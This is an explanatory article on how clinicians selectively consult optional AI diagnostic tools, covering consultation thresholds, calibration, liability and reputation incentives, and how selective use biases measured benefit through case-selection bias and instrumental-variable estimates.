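# Selective Use of AI Decision Support by Clinicians and Its Effect on Measured Benefit

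## What selective use of a diagnostic tool is

Artificial intelligence (AI) decision support is software that helps a clinician assess a patient, for example by suggesting a likely diagnosis or marking a suspicious area on a scan, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Many of these tools are optional. Selective use means that a clinician chooses to use such a tool for some cases and not for others. This makes it harder to measure whether the tool helps, because clinicians do not pick those cases at random.

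Suppose two general practitioners, Ames and Bell, work in the same clinic and have the same diagnostic tool in their record system. Ames opens it only when she is unsure, which is for about one patient in ten, while Bell opens it for everyone. The tool makes both of them somewhat more accurate whenever they look at it. If researchers compared the patients for whom Ames opened the tool with the rest of her patients, they would probably find more wrong diagnoses with the tool than without it, because she used it for her hardest cases. If they averaged over all her patients, they would find a small gain, because she didn't use the tool for about nine in ten of them. Bell would have no current cases without the tool, so the researchers would need his records from before it arrived, or a colleague who works without it, for comparison.

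### How the advice reaches the clinician

The term "clinical decision support" covers more than diagnosis. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, repeats a 2014 list that runs from computerized alerts to documentation templates and diagnostic support. US law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Other decision support can fall outside device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The rule presupposes that clinicians have their own judgement to compare with the software's. Whether they look at the software's output at all depends a lot on how it gets to the screen.

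Some software shows its output in every case. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions in medicine and other fields, describes two versions of this. The AI's answer appears either together with the case or only after the person has made a first judgement. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* gives the terms used in radiology. A "concurrent reader" is AI whose results the radiologist sees while reading the images. A "second reader" analyses the images again after the radiologist has read them alone. A "first reader" analyses the images first, and the radiologist then judges the candidates it has marked.

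Other software runs only when the clinician opens it, and a third kind starts automatically when something in the record meets a preset condition. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that has worked both ways. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built it on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). In the February 2024 version, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose what to get feedback on and read the answer. In the January 2025 version, the software runs in the background each time the clinician leaves a key field, such as the one for diagnosis or medications. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician may view or ignore. A red alert opens as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge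 before continuing.

Clinicians can use a tool selectively only if they can choose whether to look at it. The button gave Penda's clinicians that choice for every patient. The newer version triggers itself, but clinicians can still choose whether to look at yellow alerts, though not red ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed arrangement, in which German radiologists could read each mammogram either in their usual viewer or in one with AI support. In the AI viewer, an alert appeared automatically, but only if the radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious and the software had rated it highly suspicious.

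Experiments have mostly studied people who could not choose whether to consult the AI. A review of 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023 broke them down into 131 sequences of interaction. The AI's answer appeared alongside the case in 67 of these. In 14, participants had to request the answer to see it, and the request was truly optional in only three.

### Consulting and following

Consulting a tool means opening it or looking at its output, whatever the clinician does next. Following it means consulting it and then giving the answer it recommends. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mere presence of an advisor adds a decision about whether to consult, follow or disregard it.

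In practice, clinicians make several such decisions in a row. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) divides a consultation with a language model into deciding whether to use it, working out how to phrase the question, interpreting the output and deciding whether to act on it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) maps much the same sequence for the button version of AI Consult. The clinician first takes the history and may not open the tool if the case looks familiar. Otherwise, the clinician picks one of several prompts, reads the recommendations and decides whether to follow them. If the patient goes for a test, the clinician decides again whether to use the tool when the results arrive.

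Suppose a clinician sees a young patient with several weeks of recurrent fever, joint pain and a rash. She opens the tool, which suggests an autoimmune disease, but she thinks an infection is more likely and treats for that. She has consulted the tool but not followed it. If she had already suspected an autoimmune disease and treated for that, she would count as following the tool even though it had not changed her decision. A high rate of following is therefore weak evidence that the tool influenced clinicians, unless researchers recorded what the clinicians thought before they consulted it.

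This distinction matters when improving a tool. Better advice does little for clinicians who never open the tool, while those who read the advice and reject it won't be helped much by a more prominent button.

It can be hard to tell whether a clinician consulted the tool, though. The German mammography software put a "normal" tag on examinations that it rated highly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from the AI viewer. A radiologist who noticed that the tag was missing and switched to the usual viewer had, in the strict sense, consulted the AI, because the tag was part of its output. But the study would have recorded that reading as done without AI.

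### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Ames opens the tool when she feels unsure, which is not always when she is wrong. Confidence here means the clinician's estimate, before seeing the AI's output, of the chance that their judgement is right. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

Suppose Ames makes 100 diagnoses and gives each a 90 percent chance of being right. If 90 turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A doctor can be well calibrated without being good at diagnosis. For example, a doctor who gives every diagnosis a 60 percent chance of being right, and is right 60 times in 100, is perfectly calibrated even though 40 of those diagnoses are wrong.

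Overconfidence is the more serious problem for selective use. Suppose Ames opens the tool whenever her confidence is below 80 percent, her consultation threshold. Her confidence in all 100 of these diagnoses is above that threshold, so she doesn't consult the tool for any of them, and the 30 wrong ones go unchecked. Even an excellent tool would not help those patients. Underconfidence is a milder problem, because the doctor spends time consulting the tool about diagnoses that were mostly right already.

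The rating is taken "before seeing the AI's output" because a later rating would partly measure how the answer was worded. Language models tend to phrase their answers confidently, and Hunton and colleagues warn that a fluent response can make a clinician feel that a question is settled when the underlying uncertainty is as large as before. Clinicians also have few chances to correct their calibration because, as Wolczynski and colleagues note, physicians often get no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right.

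### Four patterns of use

Clinicians with the same optional tool can settle into quite different habits. Four are worth naming.

Ames consults the tool *only when unsure*. This is perhaps what most people imagine when they hear that a tool is optional, and some clinicians report using AI this way. The German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* most often mentioned using AI to generate diagnostic possibilities in ambiguous cases. Some of the Kenyan clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they used AI Consult only for complex or ambiguous cases.

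Clinicians may consult a tool *mainly when sure* for reassurance or convenience. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma and found that experienced ones often valued AI as a check on a decision they had already reached. Convenience also played a part for some of the German radiologists, who read the examinations tagged "normal" one after another in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their example fits imperfectly because the tag came from the AI and not from the radiologist's own confidence. Still, they read the easy cases with the tool and the difficult ones without it.

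Bell always consults the tool, but a clinician can also choose never to, even when the software is designed to show its output every time. In the melanoma interviews, one dermatologist described turning off the AI that marks changes between successive skin images, because it circled so many of them.

Selective use means consulting the tool only when unsure or only when sure. Always consulting it and never consulting it are the limiting cases, and real clinicians may only come near them. Eisemann and colleagues found some pairs of readers who usually used the AI viewer and others who rarely did. A clinician's pattern can also change, since someone who tries a new tool on every patient for a month may later keep it for puzzling cases.

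### Two meanings of "adoption"

Reports on new tools often give an adoption figure, which can mean either the share of clinicians who ever use the tool or the share of eligible cases in which they consult it (the usage rate).

If ten doctors see 100 patients each and every doctor opens the tool for five of them, adoption is 100 percent of doctors but 5 percent of cases. The two measures differ because a single consultation makes a doctor a user, and because doctors with more patients have more weight in the case count than in the doctor count. The same usage rate can also come from different patterns of use. At 50 percent of cases, half the doctors may be consulting the tool for every patient and the other half never, or all of them may be consulting it for the half of their patients they find harder. A study would need to treat these two patterns very differently.

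In the German screening study, the rate of AI use varies widely depending on what is counted. Of the 119 radiologists, 110 (92 percent) read examinations that fell into the AI-supported group. This is an upper limit on the share who used the AI viewer, because an examination entered that group if either of its two initial readers used it. The group included 56 percent of all examinations, but in most of these only one reader used the viewer, so it was used in about 40 percent of individual readings.

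Sometimes researchers can get only one of the counts from the records. The system logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed showed whether anyone had used AI Consult at each visit, along with the clinic, the date and a few other details, but they did not identify the individual clinician. Their adoption figures are therefore shares of visits. They nonetheless plotted these figures against thresholds from Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, which concerns the share of people who have adopted something.

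### When the software withholds its answer

Selective use by clinicians is easy to confuse with AI abstention, also called selective prediction, in which the software, or a rule built around it, withholds answers that are uncertain or likely to mislead.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) built an example for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Their model scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. When the system withheld a score, the clinician saw a message saying that the model deferred to them, sometimes next to a score for another of the conditions.

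A clinician who reads that message wanted advice, or at least had no objection to it, and now knows that the system withheld something. Ames, by contrast, acts on her own confidence when she leaves her tool closed, without knowing what it would have shown. Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations of selective prediction rely on simulations based on the assumption that, after such a message, clinicians decide exactly as they would without AI. They recruited 259 clinicians to test that assumption.

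Both kinds of selection can occur in the same product. The German mammography software gave neither a "normal" tag nor an alert when its prediction was not confident, which happened in roughly two in five examinations in the AI-supported group. In these cases a radiologist had chosen the AI viewer but received no prediction from it, and the examinations still count as read with AI.

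## Why a clinician would open the tool for some cases and not others

The simplest reason to use a tool selectively is that opening it takes time, and its advice is more useful when the clinician's own judgement is shaky. A short model makes this reasoning exact and can produce three of the four patterns of use. Payment, fear of lawsuits and concern for reputation can lead clinicians to depart from this reasoning, sometimes so far that they open the tool for easy cases but not for harder ones.

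### The consultation threshold

Let *c* be the clinician's confidence in her own diagnosis, *a* the accuracy she believes the AI has on cases like this one, and *k* the burden of consulting it, in time and interruption. All three are on the same scale, so a *k* of 5 percentage points means that she consults the AI only if she expects it to raise her chance of being right by more than 5 points.

If a clinician is 60 percent confident in her own answer and believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time, following it should raise her chance of being right by 25 points. If she is 95 percent confident, she does better to keep her own answer, and because she is free to do so, the advice neither helps nor harms her. Her gain from consulting the AI is therefore max(0, *a* − *c*), where *a* is how often she believes the AI is right and *c* is her confidence in her own answer. She consults it when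 *c* is below her consultation threshold, *a* − *k*, where *k* is the gain that would just offset the time and effort of opening the tool. Ames, who opens her tool whenever her confidence is below 80 percent, behaves like someone who believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time and needs a gain of more than 5 points to make opening it worthwhile.

Her colleagues may have other thresholds. One has seen the tool make silly mistakes and thinks it is right only 70 percent of the time, which gives him a threshold of 65 percent. Another trusts it as much as Ames does but is running an hour late, so she counts an interruption as a loss of 20 points, and her threshold is also 65 percent. Their usage records might look identical, but good evidence of the tool's accuracy would change only the first colleague's habits. Thresholds can also differ between one doctor's own cases, because a minute's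 delay matters less, relative to a correct diagnosis, when the patient may have meningitis than when the patient may have a cold.

Poor calibration changes which cases fall below the threshold, not the threshold itself. If a doctor opens the tool whenever he is less than 80 percent confident, but is consistently overconfident by 10 points, he will open it only for diagnoses he gets right less than 70 percent of the time.

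The model also fits Bell, who always consults, if *a* − *k* is above his confidence in every case. A doctor whose confidence is always above *a* − *k* will never consult. But nothing in the model would lead a clinician to open the tool mainly when sure, because once *c* exceeds *a* the gain is zero, and any *k* above zero is a reason to leave the tool closed.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients. She feels sure about 70 of them and is right in 90 percent of those cases. She feels unsure about the other 30 and is right in 60 percent. The AI is right in 85 percent of each group, and she follows it whenever she opens it.

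Without the tool, she gets 63 of the sure cases and 18 of the unsure ones right, for a total of 81. If she uses it only when unsure, she still gets 63 sure cases right, and the AI gets 25.5 of the unsure ones right, for a total of 88.5. If she follows it in every case, she gets 85, the same as the AI alone. She loses 3.5 correct diagnoses by following it in the sure cases, because she is better at those than the AI is.

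Now make her overconfident. She feels just as sure about the same 70 patients, but is right in only 80 percent of them.

| Correct diagnoses out of 100 | Right in 90% of sure cases | Right in 80% of sure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens the tool | 81 | 74 |
| Opens it only when unsure | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Always opens and follows it | 85 | 85 |

Selective use adds 7.5 correct diagnoses in both columns, but in the second column it is no longer the best policy. The ranking depends on whether she is really more accurate than the AI in the cases she feels sure about. She cannot tell which column she is in by consulting her own confidence, which is the same in both. (What a study would report about these 100 cases is a further question, for the next section.)

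Under a threshold rule, a clinician never consults the AI on the cases where she is confident but wrong. The well-calibrated clinician makes 7 such errors and the overconfident one makes 14. For the well-calibrated clinician, the rule is still better than following the AI blindly, but she could also open the tool for every case and treat a disagreement as a reason to think again. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's. The AI would contradict the well-calibrated clinician in about 15 of her 70 sure cases and be right in about 6 of those. It would contradict the overconfident clinician in about 20 sure cases and be right in 12. Over time, these disagreements might teach the overconfident clinician to be less sure, but only if he or she opens the tool even when feeling sure.

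The example may overstate the benefit of selective use because it assumes that the AI is as accurate on the cases the clinician finds hard as on the rest. If the AI also struggles with the cases she is unsure about, and is right in only 65 percent of them, opening it for those cases adds 1.5 correct diagnoses instead of 7.5. The *a* in the threshold should therefore be the AI's accuracy on the kind of case in front of her, which is harder to know than the overall figure a manufacturer might quote.

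### Liability and payment

Doctors may also consider how much they would be paid for using a tool and what legal liability it could create. *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, by Dai and Singh, includes these motives in a mathematical model of a doctor who can choose whether to use AI. The model is theoretical and uses no data on real doctors.

In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatment plans for a patient whose diagnosis is settled. One plan meets the standard of care, which courts use to decide whether a doctor acted properly, and the other departs from it. The motivating example is a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer. The usual dose suits most patients, but a much higher dose may be better for some.

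The doctor first estimates how likely the standard plan is to be right for this patient. She then decides whether to open the AI, which recommends either the standard or the nonstandard plan and is right with a known probability. After that, she prescribes. If the patient is harmed, he or she decides whether to sue. The doctor cares about the patient's health and about the burden that AI use puts on the patient, such as a loss of privacy. She also cares, to a degree that varies between doctors, about her fee for using the AI, any extra revenue from the nonstandard plan, and her legal exposure.

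A doctor who cares only about the patient behaves exactly as in the threshold model. She opens the AI when its accuracy exceeds her confidence in the better plan by more than a certain margin, and then always follows it. The margin is the patient's burden divided by what is at stake in choosing the right plan. As the AI gets more accurate, she uses it for more patients.

For everyone else, the law matters, and Dai and Singh compare two liability schemes. Under the prevailing scheme, the standard of care does not change and the AI's recommendation serves as evidence. Under an emerging scheme, which some legal and medical writers expect, the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care. The table shows when the doctor is liable under each if the patient is harmed.

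| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable under prevailing scheme | Liable under emerging scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | Standard plan | No | No |
| Standard plan | Nonstandard plan | Yes, and more exposed than without AI | Yes |
| Nonstandard plan | Standard plan | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard plan | Nonstandard plan | Yes, but less exposed than without AI | No |

A doctor under the prevailing scheme who is 99 percent sure that the high dose is right will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends, so her only reason to open the AI is the fee for using it. The risk is that the AI recommends the standard dose, she overrides it, the patient is harmed and the patient's lawyer points to the record. At 99 percent that risk is tiny, and she opens the AI. At 80 percent the fee is the same but the risk is twenty times as large, and she may well prescribe the high dose without opening the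 AI. The advice becomes worth having for its own sake only when she is less sure still. If she is sure that the standard dose is right, the law protects her whatever the AI recommends, so she opens it for the fee.

An example with invented numbers shows how far a doctor's use of the AI can depart from what is best for the patient. Suppose a doctor values getting the plan right rather than wrong at 100 points for the patient's sake, and using the AI burdens the patient by 1 point. The nonstandard plan's extra revenue is worth 30 points to her, and the AI fee is worth 2. If the nonstandard plan harms the patient, her expected liability is 20 points if she never opened the AI, 40 if she overrode it, and zero if she followed it. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, then under the model's formulas, she opens it when the chance that the standard plan is right is below 10 percent or above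 30 percent. A doctor who cared only about the patient would open it when that chance is between 26 and 74 percent. So patients between 26 and 30 percent go without advice that would have helped them, while those below 10 or above 74 percent bear the burden of advice they didn't need.

If the AI is instead right 90 percent of the time, she leaves it closed for patients between about 6 and 12.5 percent. She would have opened the worse AI for a patient at 8 percent, but she doesn't open this one. If her high dose turns out to be a mistake, a better AI is more likely to have warned against it, so overriding it is riskier for her. This is Dai and Singh's result that greater accuracy can reduce use for some patients. The loss is limited because she would have ignored the advice for those patients anyway, and in this example she starts to consult the better AI for a much larger group, those between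 12.5 and 30 percent.

Changing the rules only partly helps. If the insurer pays the fee only when the doctor follows the AI, she has less reason to open it and ignore its advice, but some needless use remains. The emerging scheme stops her from choosing the standard plan without opening the AI. It can also make her avoid the AI when she is sure of either plan, because a recommendation she never asked for cannot be held against her. Dai and Singh conclude that neither scheme is better for all patients.

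In the model, a doctor uses the AI for patients she is sure about only if her fee, weighted by how much she cares about it, outweighs the burden on the patient. Without the fee, she uses it only over a middle range of uncertainty, as in the threshold model, although liability and treatment revenue still shift the edges of that range. The prediction that doctors will use AI when they are sure therefore carries over poorly to diagnostic tools that earn them nothing. Where the patient pays and chooses, the decision is no longer the doctor's. For example, *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) mentions a US chain of imaging centres that offers women an AI review of their mammogram for an out-of-pocket fee.

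The model's legal argument applies even less well to radiology. A doctor choosing a treatment can protect herself legally by following the standard plan, but a radiologist reading a scan has no answer that protects her just because it is the usual one. Most screening scans are called normal, yet a patient whose cancer she missed can still sue. The model also assumes that the AI only assists, leaving the decision and the liability with the doctor, and that no recommendation exists unless she opens the tool. Software that analyses every scan automatically removes that choice. Finally, the model assumes that the doctor knows exactly how uncertain she is. An overconfident doctor would make the errors in the 100-case example as well as those caused by fees and lawsuits.

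Still, the idea that legal risk works like an addition to *k* does not depend on these details. Luan and colleagues use it in a later model of a US anti-discrimination rule. In that model, a doctor faces liability if she follows wrong advice from an algorithm that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. She therefore consults it for fewer patients from that group, so the people the rule is meant to protect have less access to the tool. But if the liability is high enough, the developer has a reason to make the algorithm more accurate for them, and use can recover.

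### How people judge a doctor who overrules AI

Dai and Singh assume in their model that overruling the AI can make a doctor's legal position worse. Several experiments have tested something close to that. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published in November by the news site Axios, describes work led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. Its jury figures come from a paper that Bernstein's team published in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

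Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rates.

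In the brain bleed case, about 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent did when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they were told the AI's error rates. When both the clinician and the AI had missed the bleed, the share fell from a half to a third once jurors learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

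So an AI that agrees with the radiologist may protect her slightly in court, but one that contradicts her hurts her case more. By a rough calculation from the brain bleed figures, a radiologist who opens the AI and always sticks to her own reading is worse off in front of such a jury once the AI flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses. Most useful AI would presumably flag more than that. But a radiologist who took the flag seriously might catch the bleed and never be in court, so the incentive to avoid the AI applies mainly to radiologists who expect to overrule it.

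The experiment did not include a radiologist who had the AI and chose not to open it. The version without AI does not cover this case, because jurors who knew she had left a tool unopened might blame her for that too. Bernstein's results are therefore good evidence about the risk of not following AI, but only indirect evidence about the risk of consulting it.

Experiments on treatment decisions have the same gap, but are closer to Dai and Singh's table. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient is harmed. The story is the ovarian cancer case that motivated Dai and Singh. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US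 adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts usually leave the judgement to a jury.

On a scale from 1 to 7, US adults rated the doctor's decision as most reasonable when she accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.45 on average) and least reasonable when she rejected that advice (4.74). German physicians made the same distinction (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings did not differ meaningfully between accepting and rejecting the advice (5.16 and 5.03 among US adults).

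These answers fit neither of the two legal schemes. Under both schemes, departing from the standard plan is risky when the AI supports it, and people agreed. But when the AI's advice is nonstandard, the prevailing scheme treats a doctor who follows it as liable and one who rejects it as safe, while the emerging scheme does the opposite. People judged these two doctors about equally. If courts did the same, a doctor who wants to give an unusual treatment would have less to fear from following the AI than the prevailing scheme implies. However, the differences are modest, and a rating of how reasonable a decision was is not the same as a verdict.

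Doctors' beliefs about the law may matter as much as what juries would do, because doctors decide whether to open the tool long before any trial. Their professional body in the US is worried enough that in November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, as Bettelheim reports.

### Reputation

A skilled doctor has less to gain from a tool, so the threshold model implies that she will use it less. In *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, Dai and Singh (2020) use a separate, earlier model to argue that she may skip the tool to show her skill, even when her patient needs it.

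In Dai and Singh's model, a doctor making a diagnosis has either high or low ability, and only she knows which. She forms a hunch, which is more often right if her ability is high. She can then diagnose from the hunch or order a test, which burdens the patient in some way but always reveals the correct diagnosis. Colleagues see whether she ordered the test, draw conclusions about her ability, and send more patients to doctors they think are good. Dai and Singh count AI tools as tests.

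In the only stable outcome where the two types of doctor behave differently, the able doctors skip the test and the less able ones order it. The test places the same burden on every patient, but it prevents more errors when the doctor's hunches are poor. Less able doctors are therefore less willing to give it up, which makes skipping it a credible sign of ability. This outcome occurs only if doctors place a moderate value on reputation. If they value it little, the able doctor won't sacrifice her patient's interests for it. If they value it a great deal, the less able doctor skips the test too, and others can no longer infer ability from it.

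Patients can lose a lot from this. Suppose the able doctor's hunches are wrong 10 percent of the time and a wrong diagnosis does the patient 100 points of harm. If the test itself does less than 10 points of harm, the patient is better off with the less able doctor, who orders it. Obvious remedies may backfire. Paying doctors to test, or making them fear lawsuits if they don't, can make the less able ones keener to test, so skipping the test remains a convincing sign of skill. In other circumstances the same payments reduce the problem. One physician interviewed for the paper had seen senior doctors do something similar, sometimes skipping protocol-required tests when trainees were shadowing them.

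AI fits the model imperfectly because it does not always give the right answer. An able doctor and a less able doctor who copies her both lose less by leaving a fallible tool closed than by skipping a perfect test. Whether leaving the tool closed would still distinguish the two depends on how much more it helps the less able doctor.

There is better evidence for the model's starting assumption, that colleagues think less of a doctor who uses such a tool. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story did not involve AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify a decision and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main decision-making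 tool. The same clinicians rated generative AI somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. They were volunteers from one health system judging a physician they had only read about, and people who know a colleague's work may be less quick to judge.

The middle figure is relevant to selective use because it shows that doctors lose less esteem when they use the AI to check a decision they have already made than when they ask it what to do. This gives a doctor who cares what colleagues think a reason to open the tool when she has an answer rather than when she is stuck. That would push use towards the pattern the threshold model cannot produce. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether doctors act this way.

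Patients may hold similar views. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 1,276 adults, found that people rated a doctor described as using diagnostic AI as slightly less competent than one who was not (3.66 against 3.85) and were less willing to make an appointment (3.16 against 3.61). But using AI can affect a doctor's reputation only if other people find out, so a doctor who worries about hers might avoid a tool that leaves a note in the shared record and still consult one privately on her phone.

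## How selective use changes what a study measures

Researchers usually know which cases involved the tool and how those cases turned out, but not why a clinician opened it for one patient and not for another. Such records can make a useful tool look harmful or a harmful one look useful. For instance, the well-calibrated clinician from the 100-case example, working without help, is right in 90 percent of the 70 cases she is sure about and 60 percent of the 30 she is unsure about. The AI is right in 85 percent of cases in both groups, and she follows it whenever she opens it.

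### Four questions about the same tool

Suppose she opens the tool only when unsure. A hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know the effect of access, which is the change in outcomes over all cases when clinicians have the tool, whether or not they use it. She gets 81 diagnoses right without the tool and 88.5 with access to it, so the effect of access is 7.5 percentage points. In a randomised trial, this is the "intention-to-treat" effect, which researchers measure by comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, regardless of who used it.

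A clinician who wants to know whether the tool helps with her difficult patients needs to know the effect of use, which is the change that consulting the tool causes in the cases where she consults it. In the 30 cases where she is unsure, her accuracy rises from 60 to 85 percent, so the effect of use is 25 percentage points.

If the hospital is thinking of making the tool mandatory, it needs to know the effect of compulsory use, which is the change over all cases if clinicians had to consult the tool every time. If the clinician also follows it every time, she gets 85 diagnoses right, a gain of 4 points. The nearest term in the trial literature is the "per-protocol" effect, the effect of an assigned treatment if everyone adhered to it perfectly. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* warns that this effect is not guaranteed to equal the intention-to-treat effect. Requiring clinicians to open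 the tool also doesn't require them to follow it. If she had to open it for every case but kept her own answers when she was sure, she would still get 88.5 right, and the rule's only effect would be to take up more of her time.

The used-versus-unused comparison measures whether the clinician does better in the cases where she opens the tool than in the others. She is right in 85 percent of the used cases and 90 percent of the unused ones, so the tool seems to lower her accuracy by 5 percentage points.

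All four figures correctly describe the same 100 patients, but they measure different things, so reporting one in place of another is misleading. The used-versus-unused comparison is the most likely to be misused this way because it is the easiest to produce. It needs only the tool's log and a record of outcomes, with no control group.

### Case-selection bias

The tool raised her accuracy by 25 points in the cases where she used it, but she appears to lose 5 points because, without it, she would have been 30 points less accurate in those cases than in the rest (60 percent against 90). In general, the difference in accuracy between used and unused cases equals the effect of use plus the difference that would have existed without the tool. That second difference, here minus 30 points, is the case-selection bias.

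Drug researchers have long had the same problem, which they call confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as severe disease, is itself associated with the outcome. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to cause fewer stomach and bowel complications than older drugs. Doctors tended to prescribe them to patients at higher risk of such complications, so in the records, patients on COX-2 inhibitors had more complications than patients on the older drugs.

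The error changes direction if the clinician opens the tool only for the 70 patients she feels sure about. The tool then lowers her accuracy on those patients from 90 to 85 percent, and her overall accuracy from 81 to 77.5 percent. But because she is right in only 60 percent of the cases where she doesn't use it, comparing used with unused cases makes the tool appear to add 25 points.

The comparison between cases with and without the tool can also change while the tool's effect stays the same. In the overconfident version of the example, the clinician is right in only 80 percent of the cases she feels sure about. If she uses the tool only when unsure, it still adds 25 points in those cases and 7.5 points overall, but her accuracy with the tool is now 5 points higher than without it, instead of 5 points lower. This 10-point change comes entirely from the cases in which she didn't use the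 tool.

Pooling several clinicians can hide the effect altogether. Suppose the well-calibrated clinician has an equally skilled colleague who also sees 100 patients and never opens the tool. In their combined records, the clinicians are right in 85 percent of the cases where the tool was used and 84.7 percent of the cases where it wasn't, so the tool appears to make almost no difference.

Researchers often try to fix this by comparing cases where the tool was used with cases where it wasn't, among patients of the same age, sex and recorded illness. This helps only to the extent that the record includes the clinician's reason for opening the tool. Here the reason is her doubt, which few records include. Two patients with identical codes for abdominal pain may have worried her to very different degrees. In the COX-2 example, adjusting for the measured risks did not fully remove the misleading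 difference. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, used simulations to investigate how much such incomplete adjustment could make intensive care treatments look ineffective or even harmful.

Comparing clinicians who use the tool with those who do not replaces one selection problem with another, because the two groups may differ in skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the selection bias from voluntary adoption as severe and treats random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available.

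### From access to use and back

When researchers decide at random which clinicians get the tool, the cases seen with access and without it are alike on average, and a difference in outcomes measures the effect of access. Its relation to the effect of use follows from splitting the cases with access into two groups, those in which the clinician opens the tool and those in which she doesn't. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* does this for people assigned to an online treatment that some of them never take up. Applied to an optional tool, the sum is:

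effect of access = (usage rate × effect in opened cases) + (share of cases left unopened × effect in unopened cases)

If having the tool changes nothing in the unopened cases, the second part is zero, which leaves:

**effect of access = usage rate × effect of use**

Averaged over all cases, access to the tool gives a clinician who opens it only when unsure a benefit of 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points. For a clinician who opens it only when sure, the effect is 0.70 × −5 = −3.5 points. If a colleague who never opens the tool joins the first clinician in the study, the pair's usage rate is 15 percent and the measured benefit of access halves to 3.75 points, although neither the software nor the first clinician has changed.

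Rearranging the same formula gives the effect of use. Dividing 7.5 by 0.30 or 3.75 by 0.15 gives 25. This calculation is useful because a trial cannot observe the effect of use directly. Nobody knows which patients the clinicians without the tool would have used it for, so the cases in which it was used have no obvious comparison group.

Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, addressed the same problem in social programmes, where some people assigned to a programme never turn up. The US Department of Labor (2017) calls the division the "Bloom method". Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that a more general version works even when some people in the control group also get the treatment. The result is called the complier estimate or the instrumental-variable estimate, among other names.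 An instrument changes how often people use a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way, and here the instrument is random assignment.

In most trials, a complier is a person who takes the treatment if offered it. With an optional diagnostic tool, the compliers are cases, because the same clinician opens the tool for some patients and not others. The word "complier" also wrongly suggests that a clinician who leaves the tool closed is breaking a rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example of a compliance standard that requires using the assigned AI in more than 80 percent of tasks. Ames, who opens her tool for one patient in ten, would fail that standard even though she uses the tool sensibly.

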